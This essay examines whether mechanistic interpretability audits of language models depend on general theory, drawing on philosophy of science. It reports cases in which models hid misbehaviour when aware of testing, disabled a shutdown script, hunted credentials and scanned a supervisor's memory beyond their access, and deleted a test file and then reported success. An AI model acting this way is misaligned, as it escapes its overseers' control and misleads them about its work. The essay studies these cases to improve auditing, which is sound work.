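# Theory-Ladenness of Mechanistic Audits of Neural Networks

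## What a mechanistic audit is and why it might seem to need no general theory

A mechanistic audit examines the internals of one trained neural network and reaches a judgement about its safety. The network is usually a large language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers choose an architecture, a body of text and a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough. They do not write the rules the network follows. Anyone with access can inspect the numbers, but nobody can tell by looking at them why the model gives one answer rather than another. Auditors therefore use tools from mechanistic interpretability, the research field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it.

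Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that our lack of understanding of how AI systems work is "essentially unprecedented" in the history of technology. One response would be to first develop a general theory, meaning claims that hold across networks about how they represent information, how they compute, or what training produces in them. Another is to inspect each model individually. Mechanistic audits take the second approach, but it is disputed whether they can do without a general theory.

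### Activations, directions and the tools that use them

A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called an activation for each token. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose a layer produces (1.8, 2.4, 2) when the model processes a sentence about a stolen password, and (−0.8, 0.6, 2) when it processes one about a lost umbrella. A direction is also a list of three numbers, such as (0.6, 0.8, 0), and can be pictured as an arrow of length 1. To measure how far an activation points along that arrow, we take their dot product by multiplying the numbers pair by pair and adding up the results.

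- Stolen password: 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 2.4 + 0 × 2 = 3
- Lost umbrella: 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 2 = 0

If sentences about theft consistently score high on this direction and other sentences score near zero, a researcher may start to treat it as the network's representation of theft.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off activations. Here it could be the direction above plus a cut-off of 1.5, where values above 1.5 count as "theft". Training a probe requires labelled examples, so researchers have to know in advance what to look for.

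A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need that. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It might rewrite the password activation as 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1). Each dictionary entry is a latent, and the number in front of it is how active the latent is. Researchers label latents afterwards, mostly by looking at the texts on which each one is most active. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million latents in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Anthropic calls latents "features", but that word is better kept for the properties that the network itself represents, because a latent may not match one.

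An attribution score estimates how much an input or an internal component contributed to an output. In a common version, if small increases in a latent raise the output by 0.5 per unit, and the latent's value is 3, its score is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. In activation patching, the researcher replaces an activation with one from another run and measures the change in output. For example, the researcher might replace the umbrella activation with the password activation to see whether the model starts writing about theft. Steering means adding a vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Adding 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) to the umbrella activation gives (1, 3, 2), which raises its dot product with the theft direction from 0 to 3. Anthropic once amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge this way, and the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

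### Why behavioural tests seem insufficient

Developers often check a model by giving it tasks and watching what it does. This works for many purposes, but it is an unreliable way to detect deception. Amodei compares behavioural tests for deceit to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them, since the answer may be informative but can't be relied on.

A more exact version of the point comes from Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same behavioural record as a model that never had the objective. In terms of probability, let R be the test record, H the hypothesis that the model has a hidden objective and conceals it perfectly, and N the hypothesis that it has none. Then P(R | H) = P(R | N), and Bayes' rule gives

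P(H | R) / P(N | R) = P(H) / P(N).

If a model conceals a hidden objective perfectly, behavioural tests don't change the odds that it has one, however many are run. A model that slips even once in a thousand conversations does leave evidence. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence as sufficient to show that a capability is present or to bound bias, but not to show that hidden objectives or deception are absent. They consider mechanistic interpretability necessary for showing such absence, but not yet sufficient.

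Something close to this has happened with a real model. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a strategy statement from its interpretability team, reports that Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found that its rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers derived a vector for "evaluation awareness" from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

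The episode is good evidence that the 0% rate was misleading, but weaker evidence that 8% is the true rate. Google DeepMind notes that several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without bringing out the bad behaviour, and says that a core difficulty is distinguishing a real effect of evaluation awareness from a side effect of the intervention.

Tests can also miss misconduct simply because it is rare, even when the model is not deceiving anyone about being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of that model, estimates that clear cases of the model covering up a forbidden action occur in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. If the rate were exactly one in a million, a sample of 100,000 ordinary sessions would have about a one in ten chance of containing any. Testers try to raise those odds by building scenarios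 that invite misconduct, but these scenarios poorly imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the worst incidents occurred. A 24-hour review before internal release missed these behaviours, although interpretability researchers took part and one run used steering to suppress the model's evaluation awareness. White-box methods therefore do not automatically solve the problem.

Not everyone thinks that examining a model's internals is the more rigorous option. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, Google DeepMind investigated by reading the model's written reasoning and changing the prompt, without examining the network's internals. The model was confused about which of two instructions took priority, and it always complied once the prompt made this clear. The team members say they used to believe that white-box methods were inherently more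 rigorous, but no longer do. The case for auditing internals is therefore strongest for properties that a model might conceal, and fairly weak for ordinary misunderstandings.

### An audit from transcript to verdict

Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card in April 2026. The company had judged the model's hacking abilities too strong for general release, so it gave access only to a limited set of partners for defensive work. The white-box part of the assessment shows what an audit involves in practice. Most of that work used earlier versions of the model, which misbehaved more often, so the findings may not fully describe the final version.

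To choose transcripts, the auditors began with a list of concepts, including deception, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (gaming the score for a task). An automated pipeline built pairs of texts with and without each concept and used them to find matching latents. The SAE covered a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. The team periodically sampled transcripts from training, recorded each latent's highest activation, and flagged any transcript in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The auditors dropped those where a latent had fired for a harmless reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a villain's lines, and reviewed the most worrying of the rest by hand. They separately selected transcripts of internal coding sessions in which the model had visibly done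 something destructive.

In one coding session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model lacked the credentials and said so. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for access tokens and finally tried to extract them from the live memory of the process supervising it. A latent that Anthropic associates with security risks and data leaks became active when the model first inspected process data, and its activation grew stronger during the memory scan.

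The auditors also used an activation verbalizer, an earlier version of the same model that they had trained to summarize the content of a single activation in plain language. It produced phrases such as "a secret exfiltration mechanism". Anthropic calls the technique non-mechanistic and warns that the summaries can contain made-up details, but still considers a concept well supported when it appears consistently in the summaries, especially across several tokens.

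These outputs, whether a number for a latent or a phrase from the verbalizer, are all readings. A verdict is the claim about the model that an auditor draws from them. Anthropic's cautious verdict in this case was that neither tool gave clear evidence that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong, but both indicated awareness that the actions might be unsafe or cross a boundary.

A latent may accompany a behaviour without influencing it, so the auditors intervened on the latent for unsafe and risky code, steering it up and down in the credential-hunting session. Steering it down reduced the hunting, as one would expect if the latent promoted it. Steering it up moderately also reduced the hunting, because the model refused more often and flagged the task as unsafe. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky action and a negative connotation, and that at high strength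 the connotation dominates and triggers a refusal. In support, it reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the latent were all negative and high in arousal. The top three, "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", had a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the latent (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). This fits the explanation but does not show that a separate refusal mechanism was at work.

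Another experiment cut off transcripts just before a destructive action and let the model continue under different steering vectors. Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more frequent and reduced deliberation, while vectors for frustration or a perfectionist character did the opposite. Anthropic found the emotional effects somewhat unexpected and offered an analogy with human rumination as an explanation.

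To examine evaluation awareness, the team subtracted three vectors from the model's activations: one for recognising tests, one for sensitivity to monitoring, and one for behaving differently when observed. Any large change to the activations might alter behaviour, so as controls the team also subtracted vectors derived from pairs of harmless sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. Subtracting the three evaluation-awareness vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, but the rate stayed below that of the older Claude Opus 4.6 without steering.

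**Writing the verdict.** The most quotable finding in the card concerns test awareness that the model keeps to itself: Anthropic found signs of it in roughly 29% of the transcripts that its main behavioural test suite produced. The underlying readings are sentences that the verbalizer wrote about one token at the start of each of the model's turns. A language model then graded whether those sentences indicated awareness of an evaluation. How common the awareness looks depends heavily on the unit of counting:

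| Unit | Result |
|---|---|
| Single turns | 7.6% show awareness, spoken or unspoken; 9.4% are ambiguous |
| Conversation branches (each separate context the model saw) | 71.3% show no unspoken awareness, which leaves about 29% |
| Whole investigations | A majority contain some unspoken awareness, perhaps partly because some end in a debrief about the test |

As a check, Anthropic ran the same analysis on 465 real coding transcripts with about 2,700 turns and found unspoken awareness of being tested in seven turns, or 0.3%. So the verbalizer does not report such awareness indiscriminately. But the coding sessions had much lower stakes than the test scenarios, and Anthropic concedes that false alarms could be more common in high-stakes deployment. A probe for the same property was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results.

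In another episode the tools gave different results, and the auditors had to choose between them. The model had deleted a test file it was not supposed to modify, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. On about a tenth of the tokens, the verbalizer produced remarks about how a grader would judge the work. The SAE showed a latent for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the relevant concept. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about what the two instruments can detect, and the readings alone could not settle it.

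For the model as a whole, Anthropic reported no significant evidence of coherent misaligned goals and rated the overall risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models". White-box findings were one of many inputs to this assessment, along with pilot use, training data review and outside testing. By the time of a later card, covering Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, citing behavioural evidence from a set of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

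### The hope, and who holds it

This procedure does not require a finished theory of deep learning. The auditors trained an SAE on the model they had, read its activations, intervened on them and recorded what happened. They can do the same with the next model. This is the basis for the hope that safety work can proceed by inspecting one model at a time, without waiting for the theory.

An early form of the idea appears in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a second-hand account of the thinking of one of the field's founders. Olah named four ways interpretability could help and considered auditing the most important. Auditing offers a "mulligan", a free second stroke in golf, because it gives developers a chance to catch a problem before they deploy the model.

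The best-known version of this hope is Amodei's "brain scan" for state-of-the-art models, which would have a high probability of finding tendencies to lie, power-seeking, weaknesses to jailbreaks and much else. Developers would treat the model and scan it again, as a doctor orders a second MRI to see how a treatment is going. Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability will reach this point within five to ten years, and he says Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He adds that each advance along the way improves the diagnosis a little.

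Amodei's comparison of interpretability to a test set explains much of the attraction. Machine-learning researchers hold back some data from training so that they can test the model on examples that didn't influence it. Amodei wants interpretability to provide a similar check on alignment. Training might teach a model to look aligned, but an internal check that played no role in training would still be independent. He therefore advises against training directly on interpretability outputs, and even against consulting them too often during one production run. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview directly on such outputs, but it sometimes fixed training problems that it had found by monitoring latents, which by Amodei's account makes the check slightly less independent.

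Disappointment has led the team at Google DeepMind to a more modest hope. It has given up complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal and now judges methods by whether they help on concrete tasks. Google DeepMind writes that "partial understanding sufficed" in the Sonnet 4.5 case. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at the company, told 80,000 Hours that he wants the field to do "model biology" on systems that show worrying behaviour and to say whether anyone should be concerned. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead and expects no single approach to guarantee alignment. This position defends partial evidence as useful, which is a much weaker claim than that a scan could clear a model for release.

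None of these people claims that audits are free of theory. "Theory-free" is a label that critics attach to the position, and it combines several weaker claims. When the DeepMind team says that deep understanding is unnecessary, it means a full account of what one network is doing, not a theory of networks in general. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes audits that people could use "without needing to understand how AI systems work internally", but he is referring to domain experts such as doctors and lawyers, and the phrase does not specify what the makers of the tools must know. *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay that attacks the DeepMind position as "quietly broken", describes it as keeping the field's tools and judging them by a chosen downstream measure, which is also a view about how to measure success.

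The strong thesis, that audits can replace a general theory, is thus a reconstruction of where these hopes ultimately lead. Amodei gives theory some of the credit for the tools. Most neurons in language models respond to a jumble of unrelated concepts, which blocked progress for a while. By his account, Anthropic had a strong theoretical basis for pursuing superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Sparse autoencoders provided a way around the problem of mixed neurons.

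## What it means for an observation to depend on theory

A doctor reads 39.2 off a thermometer and concludes that her patient has a fever. She is assuming, among other things, that the liquid expands evenly as it warms and that the thermometer had time to reach body temperature. She may never have thought about these assumptions, but if one is false, the number no longer supports her conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) explains theory-ladenness with a similar example and concludes that all observational evidence is theory-laden in this sense.

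A reading R is theory-laden as evidence for a verdict V if R supports V only when some theoretical claim A is true. When A is not under test, it is an auxiliary assumption. Readings from latents, probes and kitchen scales all meet this definition, so saying that an audit depends on theory is a weak objection unless the critic also shows that the dependence does harm.

### Where theory enters

Theory can affect what an observer notices. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the same dawn. Tycho, who believed that the sun circles the earth, sees the sun rise. Kepler sees the earth turn towards a stationary sun. Thomas Kuhn made a related point in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) about a stone swinging on a string. A follower of Aristotle would have measured the stone's weight,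 its starting height and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo measured the radius, the angle and the time per swing.

Kuhn's Aristotelian is hypothetical, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a real case. In 1875 Arthur Worthington began studying splashing drops by lighting them with a flash and drawing what he had seen. His drawings showed neat, symmetrical splashes. When he switched to photography in 1894, the photographs showed irregular ones. He went back to his old drawings and found some irregular splashes that he had dismissed as accidents.

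Expectation doesn't always determine what observers see, however. Siegel and Silins, in *Theory Dependence and Observation*, describe the astronomers who prepared for the 1874 transit of Venus. They trained on models to see the "black drop effect", in which the planet's image seems to stretch as it crosses the sun, but most failed to see it during the transit.

Theory also affects what the words of a report mean. A chemist who drips a liquid onto litmus may report a change of colour, a liquid with a pH below 7, or an acid, and each report commits her to more chemistry than the one before. Similarly, an auditor might report the same number on a screen as "latent 4,012 is active", "the deception latent is active" or "the model is being deceptive".

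The French physicist Pierre Duhem was more concerned with instruments. His 1906 book, translated into English as *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1954), describes a physicist who watches a small iron bar with a mirror attached swing back and forth, and says he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. A visitor who knows no physics can see everything the physicist sees and still not make that observation. Duhem allowed that in a science without mathematical theory, experimenters could follow the physiologist Claude Bernard's advice to stay away from "fixed ideas". But he held that a physicist could not set theory aside, because without it he could neither adjust his instruments nor interpret them. Duhem added that a physiologist who uses a thermometer relies on physical theory too.

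Brain imaging depends on a long chain of such assumptions. A scanner makes protons in the blood emit radio signals, which fade at a different rate where the blood carries more oxygen. Algorithms estimate oxygen levels from those signals, then use further assumptions about how blood flow follows the firing of neurons to turn the estimates into a coloured map. The map would look just as convincing if blood flow did not follow neural firing in some region.

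Auditors of neural networks have an advantage because they can read every activation exactly instead of estimating it from something else. Their observations still depend on theory through the tools they apply to the activations. An SAE, for example, breaks activations down into a few directions whether or not the network itself works that way.

Finally, theory can determine which data researchers collect. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd reports on a researcher who studied orgasms in female stumptail macaques and set his equipment to start recording when the male's heart rate rose. He knew that most of the orgasms occurred among females alone, but he was interested only in those he considered important. No later analysis could recover the data he had not recorded. In the Mythos Preview audit, Anthropic used a list of concepts to decide which latents to monitor, so the monitoring could not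 flag a transcript for a worrying concept that was not on the list.

### Three neighbouring problems

Underdetermination is the problem that several theories can fit the same data. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both tested gases by mixing them with nitric oxide in a tube over water and noting how much the water level changed. They reported the same water levels, but Priestley took the change to measure phlogiston, a substance he believed burning things release, while Lavoisier came to think it measured free oxygen.

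More data of the same sort may not help, because our theories generalise from finite data and observations never entail them, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary philosophy of science* points out. The behavioural tests that cannot distinguish a perfectly concealed objective from no objective have this problem even if everyone agrees about the transcripts. Theory-ladenness instead concerns what someone must already accept to use a reading as evidence.

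Duhem's argument connects the two. A theory usually predicts an observation only together with auxiliary assumptions. If the observation does not occur, the theory and the assumptions cannot all be true, but logic alone does not determine which is false. Astronomers who do not find a star where they expect it can attribute the error to the telescope rather than to their theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem* summarises his conclusion that experiments do not straightforwardly refute hypotheses and that there are no crucial experiments. An auditor who finds no sign of deception in a model's activations is in the same position, since either the model is honest or the tool cannot detect the way this model represents deception.

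A test is circular when it relies on the theory it is supposed to test. Many observations depend on theory without being circular. Kosso (1998), in *Observation*, argues that an observation avoids circularity if the theories behind it are independent of the theory under test. For example, astronomers can use optics to test a claim about planets because optics does not depend on that claim.

An experiment can assume the theory it tests and still test it fairly. Robert Millikan designed his oil-drop experiment on the assumption that electric charge comes in equal units, but he could still have measured charges that were not multiples of any common unit. The risk came from how he selected his results. In April 1912 he wrote "Publish" beside the data for one drop, then calculated a charge that differed from his other values and wrote "Won't work". He never published the result or explained why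 he had left it out. If he had left out every drop that did not fit, his published results would have supported his assumption whatever he measured.

Physicists who detect gravitational waves from merging black holes have a harder case, because they use models based on general relativity to extract the signal and also want to test those models against it. They look for tests that the theory could still fail. In one, they subtract the modelled signal from the data and check whether the remainder looks like noise. In another, they estimate the black holes' properties separately from the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal and compare the results.

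Researchers' values can also make a study misleading, even when every instrument works and every theory is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses research on whether home births are less safe than hospital births for low-risk parents in the United States. Studies that conclude they are less safe typically count deaths, which are rare in both settings, and leave out caesareans and episiotomies, which are relatively common in hospitals. The result depends on what the researchers consider a harm. What counts as a good explanation also depends on its purpose. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, judges methods by whether they help on concrete tasks. This is a decision about what explanations are for, and it does not establish whether a latent corresponds to anything in the network.

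### How experimenters came to trust their instruments

In the 1920s two laboratories disagreed about whether certain elements give off charged particles under radioactive bombardment. Observers sat in the dark and counted faint flashes on a screen. Hans Pettersson's assistants saw flashes from silicon and several other elements, while Ernest Rutherford's did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and, without telling the assistants, switched between normal conditions and a set-up in which no particles could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both. Chadwick did not need a theory of the nucleus to discredit the counts, because everyone agreed that there was nothing to see in the second set-up.

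The best-known argument that we can justifiably trust instruments without much theory comes from the philosopher Ian Hacking. Under a low-powered electron microscope, blood platelets contain small dark dots known as dense bodies. *Microscopes*, a chapter of Hacking's 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, describes how his teacher Richard Skaer set out to show that the dots were artefacts of the microscope. Skaer fixed slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, photographed them with the electron microscope, and then photographed the same squares by fluorescence. The dots had the same arrangement in both sets of photographs. After looking at them for about five minutes, Skaer concluded that the dots were not artefacts.

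The transmission of electrons and the re-emission of light have almost nothing in common, so it would be a very strange coincidence if both repeatedly produced the same false pattern. Suppose each microscope shows a false dot at a given spot in 1/20 of slices. If the causes are unrelated, both will show one there in 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400 of slices. If they share a cause, such as damage from the cutting, both may show it in the full 1/20, and the second microscope then adds no evidence. Skaer's comparison is therefore strong evidence against an artefact of the electron microscope, but much weaker evidence against damage the slices suffered before he photographed them.

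Hacking concludes that people need theory to build a microscope but not to use one. He supports this with a story from the chemist and philosopher Heinz Post. Microscopists first explained the pictures from the field emission microscope as something like shadows of molecules. They later decided that diffraction, the bending of waves around an object, produced the pictures, but they went on trusting them. Biologists also learn to recognise artefacts by practice, and they can inject fluid into the part of a cell they see and watch what happens.

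This helps auditors, who can intervene on a network more easily than any biologist can on a cell. But Skaer's result established only that something was in the platelets at those places, and nobody needed to know what dense bodies were to reach it. Hacking recalls that *Life* magazine printed an electron micrograph in 1947 as the first photograph of the gene. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent later said that the title made no sense, given how little anyone then understood about genes. Independent tools might similarly show that a pattern in a network's activations is real without settling whether "deception" is the right name for it.

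Thermometers posed a more basic problem, because at first there was no independent instrument to compare them with. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang describes this problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To test whether mercury expands evenly with temperature, one must plot its volume against temperature, which requires a thermometer one already trusts. Instrument makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the distance between them into equal degrees. Thermometers with different liquids then agreed at both ends but not in the middle. When a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, an alcohol one read about 44 and a water one about 26.

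In the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which liquid made the most accurate thermometer. He mixed hot and cold water in known proportions, calculated the temperature the mixture should have, and compared it with the thermometers' readings. Mercury came closest. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming, which nobody could verify without a trustworthy thermometer.

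In the 1840s, Victor Regnault made more progress by relying on fewer assumptions. If temperature is a real quantity, it has only one value at a given place and time, so thermometers of a sound type must at least agree with each other. Regnault found that mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass increasingly disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when filled with air of different densities. He therefore chose air thermometers without needing a theory of what heat is. His test could rule out a type of thermometer but not prove that one was accurate, because all air thermometers might share an error. A theoretical reason for trusting gases came later, when William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) defined temperature through thermodynamics.

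Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration, in which each standard is good enough to help build a better one. People first accepted thermometers because the readings roughly matched the feeling of hot and cold, and later used thermometers to correct that feeling.

That route is not always open. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Changing Order* (1985), studied a dispute that began when the physicist Joseph Weber announced in 1969 that his large aluminium bars had detected gravitational waves. Other groups built their own bars and found nothing. Either Weber was wrong or the other detectors were not good enough. To decide, physicists needed to know what a good detector would find, but they needed a good detector to find that out. Collins called this circularity the experimenters' regress. He contrasted the dispute with building a certain type of laser, where nobody argues about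 success because a working one can vaporise concrete. In Weber's case, he concluded, experiments alone did not end the dispute, and judgements about people and plausibility helped to end it.

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, objected that Weber's critics had better reasons than that. They had fed artificial pulses of known energy into the detectors, and their analysis method picked up the pulses better than Weber's did. Weber replied that real gravitational waves might have a different shape from the pulses. Franklin seems right that the critics had largely escaped the circle, but such calibration helps only as far as the artificial signal resembles the real one.

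The regress can arise on a small scale whenever two audit tools disagree. In the case of the deleted test file, Anthropic trusted the verbalizer over the SAE, which it suspected was too small to have a latent for graders. If the missing latent were the only evidence that the SAE was too small, the auditors would be judging the instrument by the result they expected. Evidence that small SAEs miss concepts known to be present would avoid this circularity.

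### A test for harmful dependence

These cases suggest a practical test. An auditor's dependence on an assumption is harmful when three conditions hold together:

- The assumption is doubtful.
- It decides the verdict, so that giving it up would change what the auditor concludes.
- The only checks on it come from tools that share it.

In terms of probability, the auditor's confidence in a verdict V after a reading R is

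P(V | R) = P(V | R, A) × P(A | R) + P(V | R, not A) × P(not A | R).

In an invented example, V is the claim "the model knows it is being tested" and A is the assumption that a certain latent represents this knowledge. The auditor gives A a probability of 0.7. The latent's reading makes V 95% likely if A is true and 20% likely if A is false. Her confidence in V should be 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.725. With other evidence that made V 90% likely even if A were false, the total would be 0.935, and her doubts about the latent would hardly matter.

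Now suppose she checks the assumption with a second tool. If the check succeeds 90% of the time when A is true and 20% of the time when A is false, a success raises the probability of A from 0.7 to about 0.91, and her confidence in V to about 0.89. If the second tool relies on the same assumption, the check may succeed 90% of the time whether or not A is true. Her confidence then stays at 0.725, even though the two tools agree.

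The Michelson–Morley experiment shows why it matters whether an assumption decides the verdict. It looked for the earth's motion through the aether, the medium that physicists believed carried light, by comparing how long light took to travel along two perpendicular arms. To calculate the expected effect, the experimenters assumed that the arms stayed the same length as they moved. Defenders of the aether later proposed that moving objects contract. The philosopher Ronald Laymon argues that either assumption would have given the same result in that calculation, ignoring terms too small to matter. If so, the experimenters' assumption did not distort the calculation, even though it was doubtful and came from the theories in dispute.

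An auditor can often find out whether a verdict depends on an assumption by changing the assumption and repeating the analysis. The philosophers Jamee Elder and Juliusz Doboszewski recommend a similar method for black-hole astronomy, in which researchers weaken an assumption, record how much the result changes, and include that variation in the reported error. They also suggest comparing the data with specific rival theories.

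The test is a rule of thumb. Siegel and Silins say that philosophers still lack a theory of which kinds of dependence are most troubling and why. Applying the third condition requires some knowledge of how the tools work, because nobody can judge from their outputs whether two instruments are independent. That knowledge can be modest. Skaer had to know that electrons and fluorescent light behave differently but did not need a theory of blood.

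Votsis (2014), in *Perception and Observation Unladened*, argues that theory typically does not make reports of ordinary observation false, or at least not irreversibly. Pettersson's reports of flashes and Worthington's of splashes fit that view, since other people or better equipment eventually corrected them. Auditors examining a model before release may have only days to reach a verdict, which leaves less time for correction.

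### What interpretability inherited

Whether audit tools share assumptions depends partly on where the tools came from. Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for the concepts, methods and standards that a scientific community takes for granted. On his account, a new field has no paradigm at first. Once it acquires one, researchers use it to solve puzzles until unsolved anomalies pile up and cause a crisis, in which they begin to question the field's foundations. People in mechanistic interpretability often call their field "pre-paradigmatic", but Sharkey (2025) argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that it took nearly all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older tradition of modelling the mind with artificial neural networks.

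The inherited ideas include the view that networks represent things, that they can spread one representation over many neurons, and that several representations can add together in the same neurons. Sharkey traces the last of these to work from 1990. The methods also have precedents in neuroscience. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel identified the role of neurons in the visual system by finding what made them respond most, much as interpretability researchers label latents by the texts that activate them most. Neuroscientists also cool or burn parts of the brain to see what changes. In the 1990s they used sparse coding, the idea behind the SAE. The typical discoveries are similar too. In 2005 neuroscientists found a neuron in a human brain that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 interpretability researchers found one in an artificial network that responded to Donald Trump.

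Sharkey describes two "waves", or smaller paradigms, within this tradition. From about 2012, researchers looked for meaning in individual neurons, but they had trouble with neurons that had mixed meanings, which neuroscientists had already observed in brains. The second wave began in 2022 with close study of superposition, and researchers soon turned to sparse dictionaries such as SAEs. Sharkey believes this wave entered its own crisis in 2025, partly because nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. He hopes that parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations, will help produce a third wave.

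Researchers who hoped to find neurons with a single meaning found neurons with many meanings, and changed their methods. This history doesn't support the most pessimistic reading of Kuhn, on which people working within a paradigm see only what they expect. But the change took several years, and the new methods came from the same tradition.

It is debatable how much of the tradition belongs to neuroscience. A commenter on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* who has a background in neuroscience points out that many of the ideas date from a time when psychology, neuroscience and AI overlapped heavily, and that switching off a component to see what happens is normal in almost any science. Sharkey concedes that his view is subjective and that interpretability could count as pre-paradigmatic if one treats it as a branch of machine learning.

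Sharkey says that computational neuroscience has made limited progress because brains are hard to study. In a reply, the researcher Adam Shai accepts much of the history but thinks the framework itself is probably wrong. As weak evidence, he points out that researchers have for several years had an intelligent system that is easy to experiment on, and have not made much progress with the inherited approach. He also doubts that parameter decomposition departs much from that approach. He replaces "parameter" with "activation" in part of Sharkey's case for it and finds that the passage reads nearly as well.

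Shai says that when researchers call features the fundamental units of a network, some mean representations and others mean SAE latents. He adds that they often assume, without saying so, that a representation counts only if the network uses it. Two auditors could therefore accept the same sentence about a model's "deception feature" and disagree about what would make it false.

In reply, Sharkey predicts that current ideas are closer to the right framework than Shai believes, and says he is unsure whether the question of paradigms should change what researchers do. The question matters for audits in at least one way, because a common origin affects how strongly agreement between tools supports a finding, although it does not make an assumption false. If a probe, an SAE and a steering vector all depend on the idea that networks represent concepts as directions, their agreement is more like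 that of Regnault's air thermometers than that of Skaer's two microscopes.

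## The argument that audits rely on general claims, premise by premise

Someone who doubts that audits can replace a general theory of neural networks can put the case in six steps:

1. A verdict says what a model represents or will do, not what numbers it holds.
2. To get from a reading to a verdict, an auditor needs auxiliary assumptions.
3. These assumptions concern networks in general, not only the one under audit.
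4. The assumptions are contested.
5. A verdict is no better supported than the assumptions it needs.
6. So audits depend on the general theory that their supporters hoped to do without.

We can test premises 1 to 3 on examples because they describe the kind of inference an auditor makes. Premise 4 needs evidence about each assumption. That evidence comes later, along with the test of premise 5 and the step to 6.

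### What a verdict claims

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition. An auditor could report only that the activation of latent 4,012 stayed below 1 on 10,000 transcripts. Nobody could fault that report, but a developer could not use it to decide whether to release the model.

Saying that a network "represents" something goes beyond the numbers, though not beyond experiment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt three criteria from earlier work by Harding. Activations represent a property if they meet all of them:

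- **Information:** the activations correlate with the property closely enough for a probe to read it off.
- **Use:** the model does worse at its task when researchers remove that information.
- **Misrepresentation:** researchers can make the model mistake an input for one that has the property, by patching in activations from an input that does.

An auditor can test each of these on a single network.

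Concluding what a model believes takes more inference from the readings than concluding what it represents. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, say that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as having that belief. On this view, a model might believe that it is being tested even though no part of it represents this in a form that an auditor could find. An auditor who infers "the model does not believe this" from "the model does not represent this" is therefore assuming that belief requires such a representation.

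### A silent latent

In an invented case, a model tells its user that it ran a set of software tests and that they all passed. An auditor finds that latent 4,012, which is labeled "deception", was at zero on every token, and she concludes that the model was not deceiving the user. Her inference requires at least eight assumptions.

| Assumption | What may have happened if it is false |
|---|---|
| Deception has a common internal signature | The model deceived the user by some other mechanism |
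| The network represents the signature as a direction | The SAE could not isolate it |
| The signature appears at the layer and tokens she examined | It appeared in another layer, or earlier in the session |
| The SAE has a latent for it | The signature was spread over other latents, or lost in what the SAE failed to reconstruct |
| The label is right | The latent responds to stories about deception, not to the model's own |
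| The latent responds even to a faint signature | The signature was present but too weak to activate the latent |
| Neither training nor the model has hidden the signature from the tool | The model deceived the user while keeping the latent quiet |
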